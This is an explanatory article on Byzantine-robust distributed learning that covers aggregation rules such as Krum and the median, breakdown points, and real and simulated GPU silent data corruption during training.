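# Byzantine workers in distributed learning: random failures and crafted attacks

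## What is a Byzantine worker, and how does a server combine gradients it cannot check?

In distributed learning, many machines train one machine-learning model together. Usually one central machine, the server, keeps the model, while the others, the workers, each compute on a share of the training data and send the server their results. Some results may be wrong because a memory chip flipped a digit, a program has a bug, or somebody took over the machine to ruin the model. A *Byzantine worker* is a worker that may send any message, whether by accident or by design. A worker that follows the protocol and sends what it computed is *honest*.

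### One round of training

The usual training method is stochastic gradient descent (SGD). A model is a list of d numbers, its parameters, and a loss function scores how badly the model does on the data. The true gradient g is another list of d numbers, which gives for each parameter how fast the loss rises as that parameter grows. Moving the parameters a little way against the gradient therefore lowers the loss. Computing g exactly would mean going through all the data, so the workers estimate it from small random samples. A round, as Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues describe it in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (2017), runs like this:

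1. The server sends the current parameters θ to all n workers.
2. Each honest worker i draws a sample, computes the gradient of the loss on that sample, and sends back the resulting vector vᵢ.
3. The server applies an aggregation rule F, a function that turns the n vectors into one.
4. The server replaces θ by θ − γ · F(v₁, …, vₙ), where the learning rate γ sets the size of the step.

The server waits for every worker before it goes on. If a vector never arrives, it fills in zero.

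An honest worker's vector equals g on average, but any single one differs from it by a random amount, because the worker computed it from only its own sample. The spread of these errors is σ. A vector far from the rest may therefore come from a broken worker, or from an honest one whose sample happened to contain rare examples, possibly ones important for training the model. Recomputing the gradient would show which, but Blanchard and colleagues point out that having every machine process the same sample defeats the purpose of distributing the work. *Distributed Statistical Machine Learning in Adversarial Settings* (Chen, Su and Xu, 2017) considers federated learning, where the workers are the phones and computers of the people who own the data. The data stay on those devices, so the server cannot recompute the gradient.

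### From generals to gradients

The term "Byzantine" comes from *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982), which imagines an army camped around an enemy city. Its generals must agree on a plan by messenger, but some of them are traitors, who "may do anything they wish". The generals stand for computer components, and the traitors for components that fail by sending conflicting information to different parts of a system. Pease, Shostak and Lamport had already described such faults, without the name, in *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults*. Lamport later recalled that the generals were Albanian until Jack Goldberg pointed out that there were Albanians outside Albania.

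With ordinary unsigned messages, the generals can reach agreement only if more than two-thirds of them are loyal. Once the processors agree on the inputs, a system can tolerate unreliable ones by having several compute the same result and taking a majority vote. But Lamport and colleagues note that this works only if all the non-faulty processors produce the same output. SGD workers are meant to produce different outputs, since each computes on different data, so a vote among their n different vectors has no majority.

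*Machine Learning with Adversaries* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017) brought the idea to SGD, though *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2018) mentions earlier work by Feng and colleagues from 2014 and by Su and Vaidya from 2016. In the generals' problem, a traitor can tell different things to different recipients. Here the only recipient is the server, which Blanchard and colleagues assume is reliable, but a Byzantine worker can still send it an arbitrary message. They list software bugs, network delays and biased local datasets as causes, along with "attackers trying to compromise the entire system".

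Yin and colleagues later kept this mixture of failures and attacks, starting with crashes and faulty hardware and going on to coordinated attacks on phones. The survey *Byzantine Fault Tolerance in Distributed Machine Learning* (2022), however, defines its subject as resilience to "malicious components".

### What the definition allows

Formally, each worker i has a vector vᵢ that it would send if it were honest. The server receives vᵢ from every honest worker and an arbitrary vector from every Byzantine one, and at most f of the n workers are Byzantine. Xie, Koyejo and Gupta (2018), in *Generalized Byzantine-tolerant SGD*, add that the set of Byzantine workers may change from round to round and that the server never learns which workers are in it, though it may know the number f.

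"Arbitrary" means that the Byzantine vectors may depend on all the honest ones and on the aggregation rule, and that their senders may collude. A guarantee must hold for every possible choice of these vectors, so it also covers anything a broken machine might send by accident.

Relying on the number f is a weakness. A conference reviewer of *Machine Learning with Adversaries* (2017) asked how anyone should know it. Chen and colleagues say the server can estimate it from the system's failure statistics. This is reasonable for machines that break, but much less so for an attacker, who decides how many machines to take over and has no reason to match past failure rates.

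Even when the server knows f, some error is unavoidable. Suppose five workers send 0, 1, 1, 1 and 2, and one of them is Byzantine. The honest mean is 0.75 if the Byzantine worker sent 2, and 1.25 if it sent 0. The server receives the same five numbers in both cases, so any rule it uses must give the same answer in both and be wrong by at least 0.25 in one of them. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023) base their impossibility proof in *Robust Distributed Learning* on a similar pair of scenarios.

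### One worker defeats the mean

The default aggregation rule is the mean. Suppose a model has a single parameter and four honest workers send gradients of 0.8, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.3, whose mean is 1.05. If a fifth, faulty worker sends −1000, the mean of all five is about −199, and the server takes a very large step in the wrong direction. The median, which is the middle value when the five are sorted, is 1.0.

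A Byzantine worker can send −1000 without knowing what the others sent. If it knows the other four values, it can choose the server's result exactly, and Blanchard and colleagues use this to prove that no weighted sum of the vectors can tolerate even one Byzantine worker. Let the rule be λ₁v₁ + … + λₙvₙ with no weight equal to zero, and let U be any vector the Byzantine worker wants the server to use. The worker subtracts the weighted sum of the other vectors from U, divides by its own weight λₙ, and sends the result, which makes the total exactly U. For the mean, it sends nU minus the sum of the honest vectors. To turn the honest mean of 1.05 into −1.05, so that the model climbs where it should descend, the fifth worker sends 5 × (−1.05) − 4.2 = −9.45.

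Changing the weights does not help. The server could set λₙ to zero, but only if it knew which worker to silence.

### Five aggregation rules

The table lists the mean and four alternatives, with their outputs for the values above. The trimmed mean drops one value at each end (b = 1), and Krum allows for one Byzantine worker (f = 1).

| Rule | Formula | Output for 0.8, 1.0, 1.1, 1.3, −1000 |
| --- | --- | --- |
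| Mean | (1/n) Σᵢ vᵢ | −199.16 |
| Coordinate-wise median | in each coordinate, the median of the n values | 1.0 |
| Trimmed mean | in each coordinate, drop the b largest and b smallest values and average the other n − 2b | 0.97 |
| Geometric median | the vector y that minimises Σᵢ ‖y − vᵢ‖ | 1.0 |
| Krum | the vᵢ with the lowest score s(i) = Σⱼ ‖vᵢ − vⱼ‖², summed over the n − f − 2 vectors vⱼ nearest to vᵢ | 1.0 |

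When all workers are honest, people want to use the mean because it uses everyone's data and averages out the sampling noise. Its weakness is that it minimizes the sum of squared distances to the n inputs, and squaring gives a distant vector a very large influence.

Chen and colleagues use the geometric median, the point that minimizes the sum of distances to the vectors rather than the sum of squared distances. Every vector therefore pulls on the result with the same strength, no matter how far away it is. They first average the gradients in small batches, then take the geometric median of the batch means. The geometric median has no closed formula, but Xie and colleagues cite an approximation whose running time grows almost linearly in n and d.

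Yin and colleagues analyse the two rules that treat each coordinate separately. As long as fewer than half the workers are Byzantine, the median of each coordinate lies within the range of the honest values. In the example, it stays between 1.0 and 1.1 whatever the fifth worker sends. A similar argument applies to the trimmed mean, which keeps more of the data. If b is at least f and a Byzantine value survives the trimming, at least b values lie on each side of it. At most f − 1 of those are Byzantine, so at least one value on each side is honest. Both rules are still used, for instance in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Sparse Learning Revisited* (2026).

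However, taking the median of each coordinate separately can prevent an update even when every worker is honest. If three honest workers send (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), the mean is one third in every coordinate, but the coordinate-wise median is zero, so the model does not change.

Krum avoids that by always choosing one of the vectors that the workers sent. Blanchard and colleagues show that two Byzantine workers can together defeat the most obvious rule of this kind, which picks the vector with the smallest sum of squared distances to all the others. If a sixth worker joins the example and sends −199.16, the mean of all six values is also −199.16. The mean always minimises the sum of squared distances, so the server picks the sixth worker's value. The worker at −1000 could not have been selected itself, but it moved the mean to the value its partner sent.

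Krum therefore ignores distant vectors when it computes a score. An honest vector has n − f − 1 other honest vectors around it, enough to fill all n − f − 2 places in its sum, so remote vectors drop out. A Byzantine vector has at most f − 1 partners. If n > 2f + 2 it needs honest neighbours as well, and it can win only by lying fairly close to some of them. In the five-worker example, 1.0 and 1.1 tie with a score of 0.05, the value −1000 scores about two million, and the tie goes to the worker with the lower number. (The name is that of a Bulgarian khan who attacked the Byzantine Empire.)

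Formulas for Krum differ slightly between papers. The version in *Fixing by Mixing* (2023) leaves out the f farthest vectors, while the original leaves out f + 1. Practitioners mostly prefer MultiKrum, which averages the m vectors with the lowest scores and so discards less data. In *Byzantine Machine Learning* (2026), Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues gave the first proof that MultiKrum is robust, nine years after it was introduced.

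### The breakdown point

The breakdown point measures how many Byzantine workers a rule can withstand, and statisticians used it long before distributed learning. Davies and Gather (2005), in *Breakdown and Groups*, trace it to Hampel's 1968 dissertation. For a finite sample, it is the smallest fraction of the values that someone must replace to push the result arbitrarily far away. For the mean, it is 1/n, so replacing one value is enough. For the median, Davies and Gather (2007), in *The Breakdown Point*, calculate it as ⌊(n + 1)/2⌋ / n, where the brackets mean rounding down, so three values out of five must be replaced.

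One half is roughly the highest value possible for any rule whose output shifts by the same amount as its inputs when they all shift together, and the geometric median reaches it. Without some such condition, the measure is useless. Yin and colleagues give the example of a server that always outputs zero, which no Byzantine worker can affect but which never learns anything.

In distributed learning, the breakdown point is the fraction f/n of Byzantine workers at which no guarantee remains. Bareilles and colleagues prove that every robust rule needs n > 2f. The original guarantee for Krum requires n > 2f + 2, so tolerating two Byzantine workers takes at least seven workers in total.

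Differences between the honest workers' data reduce the fraction of Byzantine workers, f/n, that an algorithm can tolerate. Allouah and colleagues assume that the honest gradients differ from their average g by a mean squared distance of at most G² + B²‖g‖², where G is a fixed amount of disagreement and B is the rate at which disagreement grows with the length of the gradient. They prove that no algorithm can give a guarantee once f/n reaches 1/(2 + B²), which is the familiar half when B = 0 and a third when B = 1. For example, a group of hospitals with very different patients can tolerate a smaller fraction of Byzantine members than a data centre that shuffles its data, even if every hospital is equally trustworthy.

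Staying below the breakdown point only keeps the damage finite. Yin and colleagues analyze the error that remains when each worker holds N samples. For strongly convex losses (bowl-shaped, with a single lowest point), no algorithm can bring the error below the order of (f/n)/√N + 1/√(nN). Adding workers shrinks the second term, but the first doesn't change if the Byzantine fraction f/n stays the same. Yin and colleagues also warn that Byzantine messages of moderate size, which are hard to detect, can still do significant harm.

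### A broken chip and a planning opponent

All these guarantees are for the worst case, so they hold regardless of why a message is wrong. Lamport and colleagues did distinguish between causes at one point in the 1982 paper. They needed signatures that a faulty processor could not forge, and they treated "Random Malfunction" and "Malicious Intelligence" as separate cases. For malfunction, they multiply the message by a secret random odd number and keep the remainder after division by P, a fixed power of two. A broken processor then has about a one in P chance of producing the right signature. For malice, they give no such simple method and refer the reader to the literature on cryptography.

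Machine learning adopted the general definition of a Byzantine worker, which covers random failures and crafted attacks, and uses a single number f for both. A faulty chip's errors don't depend on the other workers' gradients, but an attacker may read all of them, work out a vector that the aggregation rule Krum will select, and send it. What is lost by treating the two alike?

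## What does a real hardware bit flip do to training?

When a broken machine sends a wrong gradient, the error often begins with a few wrong bits, the binary digits in which a computer stores numbers. The simplest case is a bit flip, which changes one digit from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0. The effect can be too small to notice or large enough to ruin the model, depending mostly on which digit changes.

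### One number in 32 bits

Computers store most non-whole numbers in a binary version of scientific notation. In the standard 32-bit format, one bit gives the sign, eight give the exponent, and the other 23 give the mantissa, the digits after the point. For a sign bit s, an exponent field E (from 1 to 254 for ordinary numbers) and a mantissa m (at least 0 and less than 1), the value is

(−1)^s × (1 + m) × 2^(E − 127).

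A gradient entry of 0.01, for example, equals 1.28 × 2⁻⁷. Its sign bit is 0, its mantissa is 0.28 and its exponent field is 120, or 01111000 in binary. The table lists the results of flipping a single bit.

| Flipped bit | New value |
| --- | --- |
| Sign | −0.01 |
| Lowest mantissa bit | 0.01 plus about a billionth |
| Top mantissa bit | about 0.0139 |
| Lowest exponent bit | 0.02 |
| Second-highest exponent bit | about 5 × 10⁻²² |
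| Top exponent bit | about 3.4 × 10³⁶ |

A mantissa flip can change the number by at most half, and a sign flip replaces it with another number of the same size. (Papers on Byzantine workers often use "bit flipping" for sending the negative of the whole gradient, which is a different event.)

*TrainSDC* (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives a rule for flips in the exponent. With the exponent bits numbered from 0 at the low end, flipping bit j multiplies the value by 2^(2^j) if the bit was 0, and divides it by the same factor if the bit was 1. The factor is 2 for the lowest bit and 2¹²⁸ for the highest. Four of the eight exponent bits of 0.01 are 1, so half of the possible exponent flips shrink it. But the top bit is 0 in every number below 2, which covers most gradient entries, so flipping that bit never shrinks such a number.

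An exponent field of all ones represents infinity or NaN ("not a number", the result of an undefined operation such as zero divided by zero). The number 1.5 has the exponent field 01111111, so flipping its top exponent bit produces NaN. Any sum that includes NaN is also NaN, so if one worker sends NaN in one coordinate, the server's mean is NaN in that coordinate. Every worker then receives a broken model in the next round.

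Large models mostly train in bfloat16, a 16-bit format that keeps all eight exponent bits of a 32-bit float but cuts the mantissa to seven bits. Flipping an exponent bit therefore changes a value as drastically as it does in 32 bits, and a randomly chosen bit is twice as likely to be in the exponent.

### Why chips produce wrong bits

Silent data corruption occurs when hardware returns a wrong result without signalling an error. Cosmic rays and other radiation can cause it by briefly disturbing a circuit. In *LLM-PRISM*, Tyagi, Hukerikar and colleagues (2026) focus more on lasting defects, which come from manufacturing flaws that factory tests missed, weak parts that fail early, and wear. Some defects hold a wire permanently at 0 or 1. Others make a circuit slightly too slow, so it gives wrong answers only at certain voltages or clock speeds.

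Error-correcting codes give memory some protection by storing extra bits alongside the data, and typically repair one flipped bit and detect two. But Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026), in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, point out that these codes cannot catch an error made during a computation. If a multiplier gives the wrong product, the memory stores it like any other value.

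In production, corruption seems to come mainly from lasting defects in particular machines. Lei, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale*, ran a detector on language-model training at ByteDance for 35 million GPU-hours (GPUs are the chips that do most of the arithmetic in training). It found 18 incidents on 13 faulty GPUs, and all recurred on the same devices, which rules out particle strikes as the main cause. Rebooting one GPU with a memory fault made it pass every offline test, but the corruption came back a month later.

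These defects can develop after deployment. Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SDCs in the Wild*, studied 23 defective GPUs, also at ByteDance. Engineers caught only a quarter of the faults before deployment, and 40% appeared about a year afterward. The manufacturer's analysis suggests that heavy use slowly changes the circuits' electrical resistance. A defective GPU's error rate usually rises over time.

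Even a defective chip usually computes correctly. When Zheng and colleagues reran the training work that had exposed each fault, some GPUs failed every time and others about once in 100 million attempts. Many faults also appear only with particular inputs. Lei and colleagues traced one fault to a matrix multiplication that went wrong only when its inputs fell within certain ranges. In 920,000 repetitions with a correct answer of −8.58 × 10²⁰, they saw only three kinds of wrong answer: a value near zero, a large value with the wrong sign, and infinity.

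### How often it happens

The usual figures are a few years old. Google's *Gemini* (2023) estimated that silent data corruption would affect training "every week or two". In 2024, Meta blamed silent corruption for six unplanned interruptions during 54 days of training Llama 3 on about 16,000 GPUs, according to *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025). That is roughly one interruption per 3.5 million GPU-hours, if all the GPUs ran throughout.

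A newer rate, from the ByteDance deployment, is one incident per 1.9 million GPU-hours, or about one every eight days on 10,000 GPUs. It isn't directly comparable with Meta's rate, which is a little over half as high, because Meta counted interruptions, whereas only three of ByteDance's 18 incidents caused a visible failure such as a NaN loss. Counting only those three gives one per 12 million GPU-hours. ByteDance's rate fell as engineers removed the faulty GPUs, from 13 incidents in the first half of the deployment to five in the second.

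Google's *Gemini 2.5* (2025) reports a rate per training step instead. The system immediately repeated any step with suspicious measurements. It repeated about 0.25% of all steps, and 6% of those repeats revealed hardware corruption, or about one corrupted step in 6,700. The true rate is probably higher, because a corrupted step that looked normal would not have been repeated.

All these rates are far below the Byzantine fractions that the theory allows for. One or two bad GPUs in a cluster of 10,000 make up at most 0.02% of the workers, compared with a breakdown point of one half. But a single worker can ruin a mean, so the size of the errors matters more than the number of faulty machines.

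### What comes out of a faulty circuit

Flipping one random bit does not imitate a defective GPU well. In *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption*, Tung, Huang and colleagues (2026) simulated a data-centre GPU at the level of individual logic gates, held one point in the circuit at 0 or 1, and ran 63 small test programs. They compared the output memory with that of a fault-free simulation and collected about 600 million corrupted values.

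Just over half of these values had become zero, 48% had become other incorrect finite numbers, and only 1% were NaN or infinite. Fewer than 40% of the incorrect nonzero finite numbers differed from the correct value in a single bit, and exponent bits changed least often. Tung and colleagues think exponent bits changed less because their circuits are simpler than the mantissa circuits and have fewer places where a defect can occur.

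Most corruption of this kind is mild. Replacing a gradient entry of 0.01 with zero produces an error of 0.01, and a mantissa error is smaller still. However, many of the zeros appeared because a fault stopped a computation from writing its result to memory that had started out as zeros. In a real training run, the same fault might leave an old value there instead.

Many values can still be affected. A fault in the control logic, which schedules the work, often corrupted 20% to 75% of the output of one of the GPU's processing blocks. The wrong values tended to appear at regular intervals in memory because many parallel computations share the same circuits. A gradient from a defective GPU may therefore contain a pattern of errors that a test with independent flips in random places would not reproduce.

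The effect of an error also depends on when it occurs in the computation. Each entry of a matrix product is a long sum, and if an error occurs in the running total, all the later terms are added to the wrong value. *Sketching the Error, Not the Product* (2026) concludes that hardware faults are "often far smaller than the flipped bit suggests".

### Putting faults into a training run

Altenbernd and colleagues directly tested what such errors do to a model by flipping chosen bits while a GPU trained LLaMA-type language models with 60 million to 1.3 billion parameters. Their tool changed an input just before a matrix-multiply instruction and restored it just afterwards, so the error could spread only through the result. They used the same random seed with and without faults, so any difference between the runs came from the flips.

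They first tested each bit position in turn in the smallest model, corrupting about one training step in ten. Flips in the middle of the exponent raised the loss, and flips near the top of the exponent produced NaN. Flipping the sign or a mantissa bit had no measurable effect.

The effect also depended on whether the fault struck during the forward pass, which runs the model on data to get the loss, or the backward pass, which works back through the model to get the gradient. Faults in the forward pass sometimes caused brief spikes in the loss but rarely had a lasting effect, and the norm (length) of the gradient stayed at its usual value of about 2. Faults in the backward pass could raise the norm to anywhere from 10² to 10¹⁹, and in some runs it became infinite.

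Most large training runs guard against such spikes with gradient clipping. If the gradient's norm exceeds a threshold, here 1, the software scales the entire gradient down to that length. This limits the size of the step but doesn't restore its direction. Suppose one entry is 10¹⁹ and the rest of the gradient has a norm of 2. After clipping, the bad entry is 1 and the rest has a norm of 2 × 10⁻¹⁹, so the step contains practically no information from the data.

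If the norm is infinite, clipping multiplies the gradient by 1/∞ = 0. The update then relies on momentum, a running average of earlier gradients, and moves the model further in the direction it was already going. Altenbernd and colleagues note that in distributed training one worker could cause this for all of them, because a single infinite value makes the average gradient infinite and clipping then discards every machine's gradient for that round. They did not test this, as all their experiments used one GPU.

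Turning clipping off was worse, because one huge gradient then stopped training permanently. The optimiser, the program that turns gradients into parameter changes, divides each step by the square root of a running average of squared gradients. The huge gradient made that average infinite, so the steps became zero.

The damage depended heavily on how often the fault recurred. The smallest model normally reached a loss of 4.30 after 1,000 steps. With a fault in one particular exponent bit at every step, its loss was still 7.38. One faulty step in ten gave 4.77, one in a hundred gave 4.33, and one in a thousand gave 4.30 again. Judging by Google's figure of one corrupted step in 6,700, even the mildest of these settings is harsher than a real run. But in longer tests of 10,000 steps, with a fault starting about every hundred steps and lasting up to five, each fault set training back by the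 equivalent of 30 to 40 steps.

Very large numbers are less dangerous than infinite ones. In *ATTNChecker*, Liang, Li and colleagues (2025) placed a single bad value in four language models' attention computation, which determines which earlier words matter for the current one. An infinite value turned the loss into NaN in 55% to 100% of trials, depending on the model and where the value was placed. A very large but finite value did so in 0.2% to 54%.

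### Many flips at once

To find out which faults do lasting harm, Xia and colleagues chose values at random from one part of a model and flipped four random bits in each, either in the forward pass or in the corresponding gradients. They recorded the largest rise in the loss and the rise that remained at the end of training, and compared these with the differences between repeated runs without faults.

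The faults ranked differently by their initial effect on the loss than by the deviation they left at the end. Attention compares vectors called queries and keys to decide which words to combine. Faults in these vectors barely moved the loss at first but left the largest final deviation, while faults in most other parts of the forward pass caused a bigger jump that later faded. An engineer watching for spikes in the loss would therefore miss some of the most harmful faults. The location of a fault mattered much less in the backward pass.

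The main test used six GPUs in parallel to train Llama 3.2-1B and Qwen3-0.6B from scratch, so corrupted gradients went into a common average. With ten corrupted values per fault, the final loss rose by 0.017 for Llama and 0.023 for Qwen. With 100,000, training diverged for both models.

These conditions are much harsher than anything in the production reports. There were 813 faults in 814 steps. Four random flips in a bfloat16 number also hit at least one exponent bit 96% of the time, whereas the circuit simulations by Tung and colleagues affected exponent bits least. The divergence is therefore weak evidence of how often a real defect would destroy a run, but the comparison between parts of the model is still useful.

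The protection that Xia and colleagues built suggests that the damage comes from flips that make small gradient entries much larger. One part of the protection multiplies the loss by 2¹⁵ before the backward pass and divides the gradients by 2¹⁵ afterwards, which changes nothing if there is no fault. A gradient entry of 0.000001, for example, has the exponent field 01101011. The fourth digit is 0, so flipping it multiplies the entry by 65,536. After scaling, the field is 01111010. The fourth digit is now 1, so flipping it divides the entry by 65,536 instead.

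With ten corrupted values per fault, this scaling alone reduced the rise in Llama's final loss from 0.017 to 0.0003, so almost all the lasting damage in that test came from gradient entries that a flip had made larger. With 100,000 corrupted values, scaling alone was not enough. The full system, which also recomputes the queries and keys and checks for sudden changes in size, kept the final loss within 0.001 of that of a fault-free run.

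### Training on machines known to be faulty

Ma and colleagues studied real faults instead of simulating them. A cloud platform gave them 15 machines that had failed its tests because of silent data corruption, and they paired each one with a healthy machine. Both machines in a pair trained the same model on the same data, using software that fixed the order of every operation. Healthy machines produced bit-for-bit identical results, so any difference within a pair came from the faulty hardware.

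To measure the error in a single gradient, they copied the healthy machine's parameters to the faulty one after each step so that earlier errors couldn't build up. They then divided the norm of the difference between the two machines' gradients by the norm of the correct gradient. The largest error on any of the 15 machines was 5.1%, and the median machine's largest error was 0.8%.

Errors of this size would be very hard for a server to detect. In the earlier example, four honest workers sent 0.8, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.3. An error of 5.1% would turn 1.0 into 1.051, well inside the range of the honest values.

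Some intermediate results were much further off. On one machine, the wrong values in one part of the backward pass differed from the correct ones by an average factor of nearly 10¹³ at the worst moment. This may be partly because a relative error becomes huge when the correct value is close to zero. Ma and colleagues measured these results and the gradients in separate runs, so the two figures do not come from the same event.

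The errors came in bursts. Some machines computed correctly most of the time and then produced a spike of wrong values. Two had their worst period in the first few steps, probably because starting a run puts extra load on the system. Another made no errors for 450 steps and then started making them.

When Ma and colleagues stopped copying the parameters, the loss during pretraining (the long first phase, in which a model learns from general text) stayed nearly identical to that of the healthy machines, but the parameters drifted steadily away from the healthy ones. The drift was about equally fast on most machines, even though some made errors far more often than others. Ma and colleagues conclude that a fault only starts the divergence, and the training process itself then widens it. The drift does not necessarily mean that the model is worse.

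They also fine-tuned an existing model, Mistral-7B, on six sets of multiple-choice questions. Most faulty machines produced models about as accurate as the healthy machine's, and their answers differed from its answers no more than if the training examples had been in a different order. The exception was a model whose loss spiked near the end of training on CosmosQA, a reading-comprehension test. It scored zero, while the healthy machine's model scored 91%. Other machines had similar spikes earlier in the same task and recovered.

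The effect of a fault seems to depend heavily on the state of training when it occurs. *Connecting the Impact of Silent Data Corruption with Different Training Characteristics*, which also used real faulty hardware, found that the impact correlates strongly with how stable the training is. Timing was also erratic in production. Zheng and colleagues describe ten runs from the same saved model on the same cluster, some of which had loss spikes at different steps while others had none.

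Ma and colleagues tested only 15 machines, each on its own. All of them had failed the platform's tests, so the sample leaves out defects that such tests miss. At ByteDance, standard tests missed more than 60% of defective GPUs. The measurements also slowed the machines, which made some faults rarer.

### From one machine to many

Training a whole model on one faulty machine overstates the effect of small errors and understates the effect of large ones. In a group of 100 workers with gradients of similar size, the server's mean reduces one worker's 5.1% error to about 0.05%. But an infinite value stays infinite with any number of workers, and 3.4 × 10³⁶ divided by 100 is still far too large. Most hardware errors therefore do little harm when the server simply averages, though a few can do serious damage.

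Zheng and colleagues found average errors below 0.001 on one GPU and around 10,000 on another. Neither circuit could adjust its errors to the server's aggregation rule, because a fault responds only to the numbers its own chip is processing.

Unintentional errors don't necessarily cancel out. A wire stuck at 1 can push the same kind of value in the same direction every time the chip uses that wire. Training is noisy and is usually expected to dilute occasional mistakes, but Tyagi and colleagues warn that this may not hold for defects that recur step after step. They modelled such defects on the circuits of a real GPU and injected them in 7,664 training runs. Language models withstood rare faults, but in certain circuits and number formats even a moderate fault rate could make training diverge.

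## How are random failures represented in theory and simulation?

To test defences against Byzantine workers, researchers usually compute all n gradients correctly, pick f of the workers, and use a simple formula to overwrite those workers' gradients before the server combines them. They rarely simulate a faulty circuit. This method takes little compute and is easy to repeat, but the simulated failures depend on the researchers' choice of formula. Hardware researchers have a similar worry about their own tools. Tung and colleagues point out that earlier fault-injection programs used "hypothetical data corruption patterns".

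### Gaussian noise

In the simplest formula, a faulty worker sends random numbers instead of its gradient. Each of the d entries comes from a normal (Gaussian) distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation s, written N(0, s²I) for the whole vector. In *Generalized Byzantine-tolerant SGD*, Xie and colleagues set s = 200 for 6 of 20 workers while training a small network to recognize handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. Xie, Koyejo and Gupta (2018) used the same settings in *Phocas*.

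The server's mean is then 0.7g from the 14 honest workers plus noise with a standard deviation of 200 × √6 / 20, or about 24, in every coordinate. The noise has no preferred direction, but with the learning rate of 0.1 it moves each parameter by about 2.4 per round, while an honest gradient entry of 0.01 moves the parameter by 0.0007.

Vectors like these are easy to recognise. Their length is close to s√d, which is about 63,000 for a model with 100,000 parameters, while honest gradients in the experiments by Altenbernd and colleagues had a length of about 2. Any two of the noise vectors are about 89,000 apart, so a rule that favours vectors with close neighbours does not favour them. Xie and colleagues call this one of the weaker attacks because its senders need no information from the other workers. In their test, the model still learned even with the medoid rule, which picks the received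 vector with the smallest total distance to the others and is not Byzantine-robust.

Other papers choose very different settings. *From Inexact Gradients to Byzantine Robustness* (2026) sets s = 1. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Tolerating Adversarial Attacks and Byzantine Faults in Distributed Machine Learning*, tried 0.1, 1 and 200 with 50 workers. (At one point they give 200 as the variance, which would make s about 14.) Even s = 0.1 produces a vector of length about 32 in a model with 100,000 parameters, because the small errors in its entries add up. Wu and colleagues also tried moving the mean of the noise from 0 to −10⁸. All the faulty workers then push every parameter in the same direction in every round, and it is hard to think of a random malfunction that would do this.

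Real hardware errors are usually far smaller than those that s = 200 produces. On 15 faulty machines, Ma and colleagues measured gradient errors of at most 5.1% of the gradient's length. Adding an error of that size to a gradient of length 2 with 100,000 entries would require an s of about 0.0003. The faulty machines also sent their real gradient plus an error, whereas the simulated worker's message contains nothing from its data. However, the worst faults that Altenbernd and colleagues injected produced gradients of length 10¹⁹, and s = 200 is far too small to represent those.

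### Wrong values in single coordinates

Replacing whole vectors is a poor model of a flipped bit, which may damage only one number. Xie and colleagues therefore proposed a more general model, in which the gradients form a table with n rows, one per worker, and d columns, one per parameter. Any cell may hold an arbitrary value, but each column may have at most f wrong cells, whereas the earlier limit was f wrong rows. They had in mind faults in the network equipment on the server's side, which can damage numbers from any worker.

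To test this model, they chose one 32-bit number out of 20 in each of the first 1,000 columns and flipped its bits 22, 30, 31 and 32. They considered this more realistic than an attack that requires knowing what the other workers sent.

The effect on a typical gradient entry is easy to work out. Counting from the lowest bit, bit 32 is the sign, bits 31 and 30 are the top two exponent bits, and bit 22 is the second-highest mantissa bit. Starting from 0.01, which is 1.28 × 2⁻⁷ with the exponent field 01111000, the four flips do the following:

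1. Bit 32 makes the number negative.
2. Bits 31 and 30 turn the exponent field into 10111000, or 184, so the power of two becomes 2⁵⁷.
3. Bit 22 is worth 0.25 and was 1, so the mantissa falls from 0.28 to 0.03.

The result is −1.03 × 2⁵⁷, or roughly −1.5 × 10¹⁷.

Almost every gradient entry is between about 10⁻¹⁹ and 2 in size, so its exponent field starts with 01. The mask changes these bits to 10, which multiplies the entry by about 2⁶⁴, and also reverses its sign. An entry of exactly zero becomes −4.6 × 10¹⁹. Only entries of size 2 or more shrink, to nearly zero.

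Xie and colleagues don't say which end they count the bits from, but it must have been the lowest. If they had counted from the highest, all four flips would fall in the lower part of the mantissa and change the number by about 0.01% at most, yet the flips stopped Krum from learning in their tests.

A random bit flip is much milder than the mask, since only one of the 32 possible single flips in 0.01 produces an enormous number, while the mask produces one nearly every time, in 1,000 places per round. However, the mask almost never produces infinity or NaN, which do the most damage to a plain average.

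A mask for 32-bit numbers also has no direct equivalent in the shorter formats that large models use, and the format affects the outcome. When Tyagi and colleagues injected permanent faults into training with 8-bit numbers, runs either recovered or crashed. With a 16-bit format, many runs had a loss spike and stayed worse afterwards, because the format's wider range lets it hold values that are very wrong but still finite.

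Another method is to corrupt each value with a small probability. Xie and colleagues divided the parameters evenly among 20 servers and multiplied each number received by one of them by −10²⁰ with a probability of 0.05%. They call this the "gambler" attack because the attacker hopes the wrong values will happen to break an aggregation rule's assumptions in some round.

Suppose the model has 100,000 parameters, so this server handles 5,000 of them. Each round it receives 100,000 numbers from the 20 workers and corrupts about 50. The chance that all 5,000 of a given worker's numbers stay intact is 0.9995⁵⁰⁰⁰, or about 8%. In a typical round, about 18 of the 20 gradients therefore contain at least one wrong number, so nearly all the workers are Byzantine by the usual definition. But the chance that a given column contains two or more wrong values is only about one in 21,000.

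This is closer to real hardware in one respect, since many defective GPUs fail only occasionally. But the formula treats every number independently, while real errors come in bursts and tend to form regular patterns in memory.

### "Bit flipping" that flips the whole gradient

A year later, in *Zeno*, the same three researchers (Xie, Koyejo and Gupta, 2019) used the name "bit-flipping failure" for a different hardware fault, one that flips the bits controlling the sign, so a faulty worker sends −v instead of its gradient v. They trained a network on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, with 20 workers, 8 or 12 of them faulty. To make the failure worse, they replaced all the faulty gradients with copies of one of them, so the server received 8 or 12 identical wrong vectors.

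The Zeno paper calls it surprising that the plain mean still learned well with 8 faulty workers out of 20. Honest workers send the true gradient g on average and faulty ones send −g, so the mean is (12g − 8g)/20 = 0.2g, and the model takes shorter steps in the right direction. With 12 faulty workers, the mean is (8g − 12g)/20 = −0.2g, and the model moves in the wrong direction. In that test, only Zeno, the rule the paper proposes, avoided diverging. It ranks gradients by trying them out on a few examples that the server holds, so it doesn't need an honest majority.

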